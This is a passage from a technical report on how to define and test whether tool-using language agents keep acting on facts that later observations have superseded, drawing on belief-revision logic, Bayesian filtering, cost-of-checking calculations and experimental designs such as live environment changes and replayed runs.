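# Stale-belief persistence in tool-using language agents: testing whether an agent acts on information that a later observation has superseded

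## What it means for an agent to act on a superseded belief

A language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions as well as writing text. The model can search files, query a database or place an order, and it reads each result before choosing the next step. A single request may take hundreds of steps, and other people and programs keep changing the world in the meantime. Stale-belief persistence is a failure in which the agent reads a fact, later receives evidence that the fact has changed, and keeps acting on the earlier reading without checking it or having a good reason to keep it.

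Testing whether an agent acts on a superseded belief requires careful definitions, because several unrelated faults produce the same wrong action and researchers use at least four names for overlapping parts of the problem.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

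An observation is anything that a tool or the environment returns during a run. The context is the text the model can read when it chooses its next step. The trajectory is the ordered record of the whole run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.

Old observations stay in the context by design. Bolin explains that each Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse computation from the previous call. Editing an earlier entry would prevent that reuse. Likewise, if the working directory changes during a run, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. The context then contains both directories, and the model has to use the later one.

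A tool output is a snapshot of its source at the time of the call, a central point of *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026). Many agents also keep no separate record of what is currently true. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the program stores past actions and observations in sequence, and the model has to work out the present state of the world from that history every time it acts.

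### The Leeds depot

Suppose an agent must ship 30 units of a product to a customer. At step 2 it queries the stock system and reads that the Leeds depot holds 42. It spends the next few steps on the carrier and the invoice. At step 7 it opens recent shipping records to look up the customer's address, and one entry records that 35 units moved from Leeds to Hull, which leaves 7 in Leeds. At step 8 the agent places an order for 30 units from Leeds.

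The log line doesn't include the figure 42, and the agent wasn't checking stock when it read the line. Still, the context at step 8 contains enough information to infer that the order will probably fail. A sensible agent would query the stock again or find out whether Hull could fill the order.

The example makes two assumptions that a real test would have to guarantee. The transfer must have happened after step 2, because the figure of 42 would already account for a transfer made the day before, and no new delivery can have reached Leeds since. An agent that kept to 42 because the log line was dated yesterday would be right. Keeping the old belief is a reasoned override, not a failure, if the agent has taken the update into account and has a reason that the available evidence supports.

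In this report, an agent "believes" a value if it answers or acts as though that value were correct. An agent that orders 30 units from Leeds believes, in this sense, that Leeds has at least 30, whatever goes on inside the model. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses a similarly minimal sense of the word, but also expects an entity with beliefs to be sensitive to new information and to show some logical consistency. An agent that never responded to new information would hardly count as having beliefs by that standard, which is another reason to use the operational definition.

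A belief is superseded when an earlier observation supported it and a later observation in the context rules it out. The earlier observation must have been true when it was made, and the world must have changed since then, which is called a world-state update. If a stock system had shown 42 by mistake and a later message had corrected the figure, that would be a correction, not a world-state update.

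### Changes that never reach the context

An observation can go out of date without anything in the context showing it. Liu and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $R$ be some outside resource, such as a file or a stock table, and let $o_i = \mathrm{read}_i(R)$ be what the agent got when it read $R$ at step $i$. Write $C_A^j$ for the context of agent $A$ just before step $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_A^j \;\wedge\; o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R).$$

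An observation is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context but rereading its source would give a different result. For example, an agent that maintains a web shop reads a configuration file under which orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent later decides that an order of 60 does not qualify. One can fault the agent for not rereading the file, but hardly for ignoring evidence of the change, because it had none. The proposed remedy is therefore to have the surrounding program watch the sources and repair or mark old readings.

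Persistence also requires a later observation, already in the context, from which the change follows. The formula omits this requirement. If the lorry leaves Leeds for Hull during step 4, the reading of 42 is stale by the formula from then on. An agent that orders from Leeds at step 5 is unlucky or, at most, careless. The same order at step 8 is persistence, because the log line arrived at step 7. The log line is an unflagged update, meaning that it is in the context but nothing there marks the earlier information as out of date.

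The formula also covers changes that make no difference to the task. If the stock at Leeds had gone from 42 to 40, the reading would be stale, but the belief that Leeds can supply 30 units would still be true. The belief that matters for a test of persistence is the one the action depends on.

Papers often discuss hidden changes and visible ones together. *Experience Rot* (2026) changes an agent's environment and measures whether the agent checks it before reusing what it learned earlier. This mainly tests changes the agent has not yet seen, but the paper's discussion of related work includes studies in which the new fact was already in the context. Hidden and visible changes are harder to distinguish when memory outlasts a single run. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that carry stored information between sessions, and warn that a stale memory can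 override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. An agent may also rely on a months-old summary because the search over stored memories ranks it higher. If the search never retrieves the newer note, the agent has not seen the update, like the web-shop agent. If it retrieves both, the agent has seen the update and may still act on the old information. A test that records only the final answer cannot distinguish these two cases.

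### Implicit conflict

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, offer a formal definition of an update that nobody announces. They study assistants that remember what users tell them, so their observations are users' messages, but the definition carries over to tool outputs without much trouble. Let $m_o$ be an old message and $m_n$ a new one. Let $a$ be an attribute, such as the city where the user lives, let $v_o(a)$ be the value that the old message supports, and let $\mathcal{K}$ stand for general knowledge about the world. An implicit conflict exists when two axioms hold. The first is incompatibility:

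$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a).$$

Given what one knows about the world, the new message rules out the old value. The other axiom is the absence of any explicit invalidation:

$$\forall m_j \in \{m_{o+1}, \ldots, m_n\} : \neg\,\mathrm{ExplicitInv}(m_j, v_o(a)).$$

No message after the old one, up to and including the new one, explicitly negates or corrects the old value or marks it as obsolete.

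Whether the output at step 7 satisfies the second axiom depends on its wording. "Leeds now holds 7; disregard the earlier figure of 42" does not, because it explicitly invalidates the old figure and so the conflict is no longer implicit. The line about 35 units moving to Hull satisfies both axioms. A bare "Leeds: 7" is a borderline case. It is an unflagged update, since it doesn't mark the old figure as obsolete, but the agent doesn't have to infer the new value. Chao and colleagues would probably leave it out of their benchmark, since they instruct the model that writes their test cases to imply the new value without naming the attribute.

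They divide implicit conflicts into two types according to which attribute changes. In a Type I, or co-referential, conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The Leeds example as told above is Type I because the stock reading and the log line both concern the number of units at Leeds.

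In a Type II or propagated conflict, a new message changes one attribute and so undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg, which implies that they won't be cycling to work for a while, though nobody has said so. In a Leeds version, suppose the reading at step 2 is "42 units, available for same-day dispatch", and the page at step 7 says that flooding has closed the Leeds loading bay until Thursday. All 42 units are still there, but the agent should no longer believe that 30 of them can leave today. To see this, it must connect the loading bay with dispatch, a link that nothing in the context states. Chao and colleagues consider Type II harder for this reason. The best model they evaluated reached 55.2% accuracy across both types.

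The weak spot in the definition is $\mathcal{K}$, because strict entailment is rare in ordinary life. In another of their examples, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday. Human experts reviewed and edited all the cases, which helps make the inferences plausible but does not make them necessary. An agent about to ship goods can reasonably use a lower standard of evidence. The log line need not prove that Leeds holds exactly 7 units, as long as it makes relying on 42 without checking again unreasonable.

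### Five ways to the same wrong order

An order for 30 units from Leeds is weak evidence of persistence on its own, because the agent could have arrived at it in any of the ways below.

| What went wrong | In the Leeds run | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| The update never reached the agent | The shipping page loads without the log line | No observation after step 2 bears on the stock at Leeds |
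| The update dropped out of the context | A summary written before step 8 omits the line | The line is in the full record but not in the text sent to the model at step 8 |
| The agent misread the update | It takes the 35 units as arriving at Leeds and counts 77 | Reasoning that uses a value which is neither 42 nor 7 |
| The agent used the update and then reasoned badly | It works out that 7 remain and concludes that Leeds can still fill the order | The current value, followed by a faulty inference |
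| The update was there and the agent did not act on it | It orders as though Leeds still held 42 | The line is in the context at step 8, and the action still depends on the old value |

Only the last row can be persistence, and even there the agent may have had a reason for its choice.

The table adapts an ordered procedure that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* to sort failures on existing benchmarks. They ask whether the correct fact was in the context, whether the task had a well-defined answer, and whether the output addressed the question. Then they ask whether the answer was right but badly formatted, whether the agent should have declined to answer, and whether it brought up the current value but went wrong afterwards. They check for these simpler explanations first, and count a case as a failure to track state only if none applies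 and the output matches an outdated or wrongly applied version of the fact. They drop cases that the evidence does not settle.

Agent programs routinely delete material from the context. Codex replaces its history with a shorter list of items once the history passes a set length, and Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation describes a setting that clears tool results when the context grows beyond a threshold. Anthropic's *Context management* announcement calls the cleared results "stale", apparently meaning old, though an old result may still be true. Because the context can differ from the trajectory, a tester needs the exact text that the model received at the moment of the decision. Deletion can also preserve an error. If the agent wrote "ship from Leeds" into a plan at step 3, the plan may remain in the context after the stock reading it was based on has been deleted. Liu and colleagues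 acknowledge that their own repair tool does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that came from a stale observation.

It is also not rare for an agent to reason badly from correct beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares what a model reports about the current state of its environment with the action it prefers. In 161 instances, the preferred action changed from the best one to a worse one, and in 66 of these, all six of the model's reports about the current state stayed correct. An evaluator who saw only the worse action might have attributed it to an outdated belief.

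In the last row, "seen" can only mean that the text was in the model's input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of failed runs, found 41 in which the agent received contradicting evidence but never mentioned it, and 19 in which the agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. Both patterns fit the row. The tester has to guess at the cause when the agent never mentions the evidence, but an acknowledgement gives at least some reasoning to examine.

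### What the papers call it

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term stale binding for an answer that gives an old value of the right variable while the current value is also in the context. A binding pairs a variable with a value. If a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, answering "gluten-free" is a stale binding, whereas naming the user's taste in music is a confusion of variables. A stale binding is the same as an old-value error. The term is narrower than persistence because it covers only stated answers, and the agent that orders 30 units from Leeds may never write the number 42.

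Fan and colleagues' term, state drift, is closer to persistence because it covers agents that act on a stale version of a fact when the current one is present. But it also covers agents that act on incomplete versions, and their benchmark includes cases in which an agent picks the wrong value because it is mentioned often, although nothing was superseded. The benchmark's updates are also stated openly in the conversation, so a system need not infer that one fact bears on another. Implicit conflict is a relation between two observations rather than a behavior, so an agent faced with one may handle it well or persist in the stale belief.

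"Belief inertia" has two meanings, and the difference affects what the results can support. Wang and colleagues use the term for agents in simulated households and similar settings that hold on to a prediction about what their last action would achieve. In 100 cases where an agent had neglected an observation, they asked the model about the relevant fact before the action, after the action, and after the result came back. The model had no firm belief at first, formed a strong but false one after acting, and largely kept it after reading the result. That belief was never true, so no later change in the world could have superseded it.

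Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, use the same words for something closer to persistence. Their agents learn by trial and error what a set of tools with meaningless names can do, and the benchmark then reassigns some of the names between tasks. The agents' knowledge was correct when they acquired it, and failed calls now show that it is out of date, but some agents keep testing hypotheses that those failures have already ruled out. The benchmark can also make valid calls fail at random with a timeout message. A timeout isn't evidence that a name has changed, so the agent should keep its old belief and try again.

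## When an agent should give up an earlier belief

An agent that has read the Leeds log line can trust it, trust the old stock reading, or look again. Logicians have worked out what an agent should conclude once it accepts new information, and the answer depends on whether the world has changed. With probability theory, we can also ask how far the agent should trust the information. If we then assign values to the effort of checking and the harm from acting on a wrong belief, we can work out when a check is worthwhile.

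### Revision and update

In 1985 the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed rules for how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) lists the eight rules, known as the AGM postulates after the logicians' initials. One requires the agent to believe the new information. Others imply that if the information is consistent with what the agent already believed, the agent adds it and drops nothing. The guiding idea is that the agent should change its beliefs as little as possible. The postulates describe belief revision, in which the agent learns more about a world that stays the same.

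Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every application. They distinguished revision from belief update, which brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed, for instance when a robot has moved something. An agent would revise its beliefs on learning that a stock figure was wrong, but update them when a lorry leaves Leeds.

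Their best-known example shows that the two can give different answers. An observer looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and can't tell which. Let $b$ mean that the book is on the table and $m$ that the magazine is. Two worlds are possible, $\{b, \neg m\}$ and $\{\neg b, m\}$. A robot then goes in with orders to put the book on the floor, or to do nothing if the book is already there. The observer now knows $\neg b$ and has to decide whether $m$ is true.

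Under revision, the observer adds $\neg b$ because it is consistent with the old beliefs, which eliminates the first world and leaves only $\{\neg b, m\}$. The observer therefore concludes that the magazine is on the table. This is unjustified, because moving a book to the floor gives no information about where the magazine was. Under update, the observer works out how the robot's action would have changed each world separately. If the book was on the table, both items are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, it is still there. Both outcomes remain possible, so the observer believes $\neg b$ and has no opinion about $m$.

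Revision would have been correct if no robot had gone in and somebody with a torch had reported that the book wasn't on the table. The new sentence is the same in both cases, but it is true for a different reason.

Aravanis gives the general form. Write $[K]$ for the set of worlds compatible with the beliefs $K$, and $[\varphi]$ for the worlds in which the new information $\varphi$ is true. Revision $*$ and update $\diamond$ then select

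$$[K * \varphi] = \min([\varphi], \preceq_K), \qquad [K \diamond \varphi] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([\varphi], \preceq_w).$$

Revision ranks the worlds once, by how plausible they are given everything the agent believes. Update ranks them separately for each world the agent considers possible, by how close they are to that world. It then takes the closest worlds in which $\varphi$ holds from each ranking and pools them.

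A shipping agent can make the same mistake as the observer. Suppose it knows that the last pallet of a product is in either Leeds or York, and then reads that Leeds has none. If no stock has moved, the pallet is in York. But if a lorry has just emptied Leeds, the pallet may never have been in York. An agent that revises its belief when it should update it will still be confident that the pallet is in York, and will order from there.

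Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update do not guarantee the sensible answer either. Aravanis points out that they require each world to count as nearest to itself but put few limits on how the others are ranked. They therefore permit an operator under which taking the book off the table puts the magazine there. He rules out such operators with a relevance condition, which requires new information to leave the unrelated parts of each world unchanged. An agent still has to know which facts are related. For example, the flooded loading bay at Leeds affects same-day dispatch, although a stock system might list the two under separate headings. Logicians call the problem of handling such indirect effects the ramification problem, and Aravanis offers a version of his condition that includes causal information as at least a partial solution.

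When an agent gives up a belief, it may also have to give up conclusions it drew from that belief. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) adapts the AGM postulates to tool-using agents whose user changes the goal partway through, and asks which earlier results the agent can reuse. It proves that a fixed rule that looks at each result in isolation cannot always both avoid invalid results and keep rework to a minimum, because a result may look unaffected by the change but still depend on an earlier result that the change has invalidated. In 188 synthetic cases, GPT-4o reused 30 invalid results when it judged them one at a time. It reused none when it only had to classify the user's change and a conventional program traced the consequences. The paper studies changes in the user's goal, but an agent that has already booked a carrier to collect from Leeds faces the same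 dependency problem when the facts change.

Revision and update share a limitation that matters more for judging persistence. Both require the agent to accept the new information as true, so they don't cover an agent that reads the log line and has good grounds to doubt it.

### The belief filter

Probabilities make room for doubt. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a framework from operations research for agents that can't observe the full state of the world, the partially observable Markov decision process. The agent holds a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state $s$. After it takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$, its new probability for a state $s'$ is

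$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The transition term $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agent does $a$. The observation term $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ if the action has led to $s'$. The denominator scales the results so they add up to 1. The agent therefore first predicts how the world may have changed since it last looked, then corrects the prediction using what it sees.

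The following numbers for Leeds are constructed. There are two states: Leeds has enough stock for the order, or the stock has gone. At step 2 the agent reads 42 and is certain that there is enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stock leaves before step 7. The prediction stage lowers the probability of enough stock from 1 to 0.9, before the agent has seen any sign of a change. Suppose also that the log line appears with probability 0.98 if the stock left and 0.05 if it did not, perhaps because clerks sometimes log a transfer that is later cancelled. Once the agent has read the line, the probability that Leeds has enough is

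$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.045}{0.143} \approx 0.31.$$

The prediction stage is easy to leave out. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) apply the filter to language agents in *Belief-State Engine*, and they admit that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted this stage by accident. They note that the omission gives a wrong answer whenever the world can change. In the Leeds case, an agent that was certain at step 2 and made no allowance for change would still put the probability at 1 when it reached the log line. The correction would then give $0.05 / 0.05 = 1$, and the agent would dismiss the line, and any number of similar lines, as clerical errors. An agent can therefore use the evidence correctly and still keep a stale belief if it assumes the world doesn't change.

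The filter also makes "superseded" a matter of degree. A value of 0.31 means the log line hasn't ruled out that Leeds can fill the order. Whether the agent may still act on that belief depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that an order from Leeds costs 100 if the stock has gone, that shipping from Hull always costs 10 more than a successful order from Leeds, and that rechecking the stock costs 1. The recheck is accurate, and an agent that finds Leeds empty then ships from Hull. Let $p$ be the probability that Leeds has enough. The expected costs are

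$$\text{Leeds: } 100(1-p), \qquad \text{Hull: } 10, \qquad \text{recheck: } 1 + 10(1-p).$$

With $p \approx 0.31$, these come to about 68.5, 10 and 7.9, so the agent should recheck. Switching straight to Hull is only slightly worse, but ordering from Leeds without a check is much worse.

Rechecking is cheaper than ordering from Hull when $1 + 10(1-p) < 10$, which means $p > 0.1$. It is cheaper than ordering from Leeds unchecked when $1 + 10(1-p) < 100(1-p)$, which means $p < 89/90$, or about 0.989. The agent should therefore switch to Hull without checking when $p$ is below 0.1, recheck when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.989, and keep the old belief and order from Leeds unchecked only when $p$ is above 0.989.

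The middle zone covers nearly the whole range because a recheck costs much less than a failed order. If a recheck costs $c$, the boundaries are $c/10$ and $1 - c/90$, so a higher $c$ narrows the zone from both sides.

| Cost of a recheck | Switch to Hull below | Keep Leeds above | Best choice at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.989 | Recheck |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.967 | Recheck, by a small margin |
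| 5 | 0.50 | 0.944 | Switch to Hull |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Switch to Hull |

When the check costs 9, the middle zone disappears. If it costs more, the agent should never recheck and should choose Leeds above 0.9 and Hull below it. Ordering from Leeds at 0.31 is never right with these costs, however expensive the check is.

The order at step 8 would have been careless even without the log line, because at the starting probability of 0.9, ordering from Leeds unchecked has an expected cost of 10, while rechecking has an expected cost of only 2. The line changes an unchecked order from correct to mistaken only if the agent starts above 0.989. If it starts at 0.995, for example, ordering unchecked is correct, with an expected cost of 0.5 against 1.05 for rechecking. The line then lowers the probability to about 0.91, and rechecking becomes the best choice.

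Kaelbling and colleagues find the same three-part structure in a small problem. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, opening the door with the tiger subtracts 100, and listening for the tiger subtracts 1. With one decision left, the agent should listen if it puts the probability that the tiger is on the left between 0.10 and 0.90. Below that range it should open the left door, and above it the right door.

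Listening in the tiger problem is only 85% accurate, so a recheck can also be wrong. An agent that can keep listening should wait until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other before opening a door. At 65% accuracy, it needs a difference of five. Repeating a stock query may not help at all. If the stock system copies its figures from the warehouse overnight, every query at step 8 will return 42, and the agent would do better to ring the depot.

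### Language models and Bayes' rule

The correction stage of the filter is an application of Bayes' rule, and several groups have tested whether language models follow the rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two competing hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, it correlates two quantities over many cases:

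$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

The first is how far the evidence should move the model's odds, and the second is how far they actually moved. All the probabilities come from the model, so the coefficient measures whether its beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. The coefficient also ignores scale because it is a correlation. A model that always moved half as far as it should would score 1, yet its probability in the Leeds case would end at 0.67 instead of 0.31.

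*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) therefore also measured the size of the updates. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as which of two types of opponent they faced. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs from the models' internal activity. For the internal estimates, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simplest game and by turn 3 of the two more complex ones. In the simplest game, Llama's early updates were about the right size and its later ones were too small. Updates also shrank in other games and models, as one would expect of agents prone to stale beliefs.

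Other evidence suggests that models overreact to new data. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose successive batches of experiments on seven datasets, including protein engineering and chemical reactions. A second language model read each model's reasoning and estimated how probable that model thought each option was. A rational agent can't predict which way its belief will change next, because if it could, it would already have changed it. Beliefs that regularly fall after being high and rise after being low therefore show overreaction. Measurement error produces the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, so the researchers corrected for it. The models still overreacted, even when the prompt left out all the chemical information.

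Akke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models revised their initial views too little when forecasting real events, and overreacted to weak signals in abstract card-drawing tasks. Language models are therefore not generally too slow or generally too quick to revise their beliefs. The direction of the error seems to vary with the task, and perhaps with how researchers measure belief.

Models do much better when they have the relevant probabilities and can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation in an invented world of protein classes and laboratory tests. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code,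 they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. A current model could presumably do the Leeds calculation if given the probabilities, but the agent at step 8 doesn't have them and hasn't been asked to estimate one.

These three experiments are also limited as evidence about persistence, because the hidden fact stays fixed while the evidence accumulates. They therefore test something closer to revision than to update. The test for overreaction would be misleading if applied unchanged to a fact that can change. An agent's confidence that Leeds still has enough stock should fall predictably as time passes, from 1 to 0.9 in the example, and the test would count that correct decline as overreaction.

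### When the reliabilities are unknown

Some philosophers doubt that Bayesian standards apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the probabilities inside a model are not probabilities of propositions and do not measure how strongly it believes anything. The operational definition of belief avoids part of this objection. With the costs above, an agent that orders from Leeds without checking acts as though the probability that Leeds has enough stock were above 0.989, even if no such number exists inside the model.

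The correct probability is harder to determine. An agent can use Bayes' rule to combine its assumptions, but not to find out how often a log like this one contains cancelled transfers. Two agents might both start at 0.9, with one assuming that the line would appear 5% of the time if the stock had stayed and the other assuming 50%. If both apply the rule correctly, the first ends at 0.31 and the second at 0.82.

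With a recheck at 1, both agents should recheck despite their disagreement. If the other numbers stay fixed, rechecking is best for any false-alarm rate from about 1.2% up to 98%, where the line carries no information. With a recheck at 5, the best choice depends on the false-alarm rate. The agent should switch to Hull if the rate is 5%, but recheck if it is 15%, which puts the probability at 0.58.

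When reliabilities are unknown, an agent can even be justified in keeping its old belief without checking. Suppose it starts 0.995 confident that the stock is in place and has good reason to think the line would appear half the time even if that were true. Its confidence falls to about 0.990, which is just high enough to make ordering from Leeds right, even with a recheck at 1. An observer who assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% would call the same order a mistake.

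## How to build an experiment that changes the world mid-task

A researcher who builds the warehouse can set conditions that an outside observer would have to guess: whether the stock really moves, how often the log contains cancelled transfers, and what a failed order costs. The researcher can also tell the agent about the last two. The experiment then has to show that the agent ordered from Leeds because it relied on the old stock reading, not because of some other weakness.

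### The procedure

1. Pick a fact that decides a later action. Here it is whether Leeds holds at least 30 units.
2. Let the agent observe the fact in the normal course of the task. The stock query at step 2 returns 42.
3. Confirm that the agent relies on the reading, using runs in which nothing changes.
4. Change the world. Move 35 units from Leeds to Hull in the stock database, so that any later query returns 7.
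5. Put the new fact in something the agent reads for another purpose. The shipping record at step 7 contains the customer's address, which the agent needs, and the log line about the transfer.
6. Require an action that differs under the old and new facts. The agent must order all 30 units from a single depot.

Step 4 matters even though the agent may never query the stock again. If the tester adds the log line but doesn't update the database, a careful agent that rechecks at step 8 will read 42, order from Leeds and be scored as a failure.

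An experimenter can easily change a fact that turns out not to matter. To find suitable facts, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, had a language model solve tasks on a computer's command line, then examine the recorded successful runs for unstated assumptions, such as that a certain folder was writable. They changed the environment to break one assumption, and kept the changed task only if the original solution now failed and an adapted one worked. For its benchmark, *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) recorded which observations reveal each fact and which decisions depend on it, then replayed reference solutions with the changes in place to verify the tasks.

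In a stock scenario, the numbers have to satisfy a simple condition. If $S$ is the stock at step 2, $T$ the transfer and $Q$ the order, then

$$S - T < Q \le S.$$

With 42 in stock and an order for 30, a transfer of 12 would still leave enough to fill the order, so $T$ must be at least 13. Hull must also hold at least 30 after the transfer, or the agent has no correct order to place.

The simplest way to check whether the agent relies on the first reading is to change that reading. If the query at step 2 returns 12 and nothing changes afterwards, an agent that uses the reading should avoid Leeds. If it orders from Leeds about as often as before, it wasn't using the reading to choose.

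The tester can also ask the agent how many units Leeds holds, as Wang and colleagues did with their household agents. But a question in the middle of a run may draw the agent's attention to the stock and so change how it treats the log line. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) formally analyzes a similar trade-off in survey research, where asking before the treatment can prime people and asking afterwards allows the treatment to affect their answers. With a language agent, the tester can copy the context at step 3, put the question to the copy and then discard it, so that the original run never contains the question.

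### Changing the environment while the agent works

In a live injection, the environment changes during the run. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes live injections for agents that book clinic appointments and approve insurance claims in a simulated workplace. After the environment shows the page with the original value, the agent's next request of a specified kind, such as opening the booking form, triggers the change. A guard prevents the change from happening twice. If the value changed before the agent saw it, the change couldn't leave the agent with a stale belief. The researchers also keep separate records of the page the server sent and the observation the model received, but neither establishes that the model understood what it read.

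Liu and colleagues make the change in reverse. Their program alters a file before the agent reads it, then restores the original once the altered text is in the context. The correct final answer is therefore the one that came with the original question, so nobody has to write a new one. But the questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset, so a model that memorized an answer in training could get it right without detecting that the file had changed. Invented stock figures avoid this problem.

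At Leeds, the stock query would arm the trigger, and the agent's next request to any other system would move the 35 units and write the log entry. Everything the agent reads from then on agrees with the new state, including the results of checks that the tester didn't foresee. The agent also makes its own plans and decides when to check, as it would in real use.

The drawback is that no two runs reach the order with the same context. One agent may open the shipping record at step 4, another may open it at step 15, and a third may place the order before opening it. These differences add noise, and some runs never test the agent. Every run also has to start from the beginning, which takes a lot of compute if the order comes after 200 steps.

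### Freezing a run and continuing it many times

To replay a prefix, the tester cuts a recorded run at a chosen step, restores the environment to its state at that point, edits what the agent sees next, and lets the agent continue many times. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that step, so everything before the deletion is identical. For Leeds, the tester would cut the recording at the request for the shipping record, then give some continuations the record with the transfer and others the record without it.

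The edited text must match the restored environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against combining a repaired history with an environment that still shows the damage. If a tester deletes the log line but leaves 7 units in the database, 35 units have vanished without a record. It is safer to branch before the transfer, carry it out in only one branch, and use the real tool to produce the shipping record in both.

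Restoring the environment is difficult. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reruns the recorded commands in order in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. After each command, it compares the output and the changed files with the recording, and it replaces the whole run at the first mismatch. Snapshots avoid the rerun but can omit part of the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued them with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

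The final score was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault. Nobody has yet measured whether such differences alter a model's behavior. The tester can still fairly compare two arms that branch from the same restored state, but needs a comparison with the live run to draw conclusions about the recorded run.

A model's output varies from one continuation to the next, so a single pair of continuations can't establish what caused a difference. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes this limitation in its own case studies. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) continue each restored run five times after replacing one action. They compare the results with five continuations that repeat the agent's original action, because an agent may recover by luck or because it was restarted. A Leeds experiment should likewise restore and continue the runs in its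 no-update arm. Repeats can take a lot of computation, however. *Executable Prefix Values* needed 331 continuations on average to trace how the chance of success changed over a single run. Repeats also can't replace a varied set of recordings, because some prefixes lead to the same next action again and again, as *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports.

Each continuation should run until the agent places the order. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect through later choices. An agent might read about the transfer, finish the invoice and only then query the stock. A test that scored only the step after the log line would count that agent as having ignored it.

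Replay guarantees that the agent receives the update, and it holds the earlier context constant. But it can't show whether the agent would have opened the shipping record on its own. It also works poorly when there is a long gap between the update and the decision. If the tester inserts the log line 20 steps before the cut, the agent wrote those 20 steps without having seen it. The context then appears to show an agent that read about the transfer and ignored it, and the model may do the same. For long gaps, the tester should cut the transcript at the log line and let the agent generate the steps between it and the decision.

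### When the agent chooses what to read

In a live run, the agent may never open the shipping record. Discarding such runs could bias the results, because the agents that open the record may also be the ones that handle it well. This is a risk even though an agent that never saw the update can't have persisted in a stale belief despite it.

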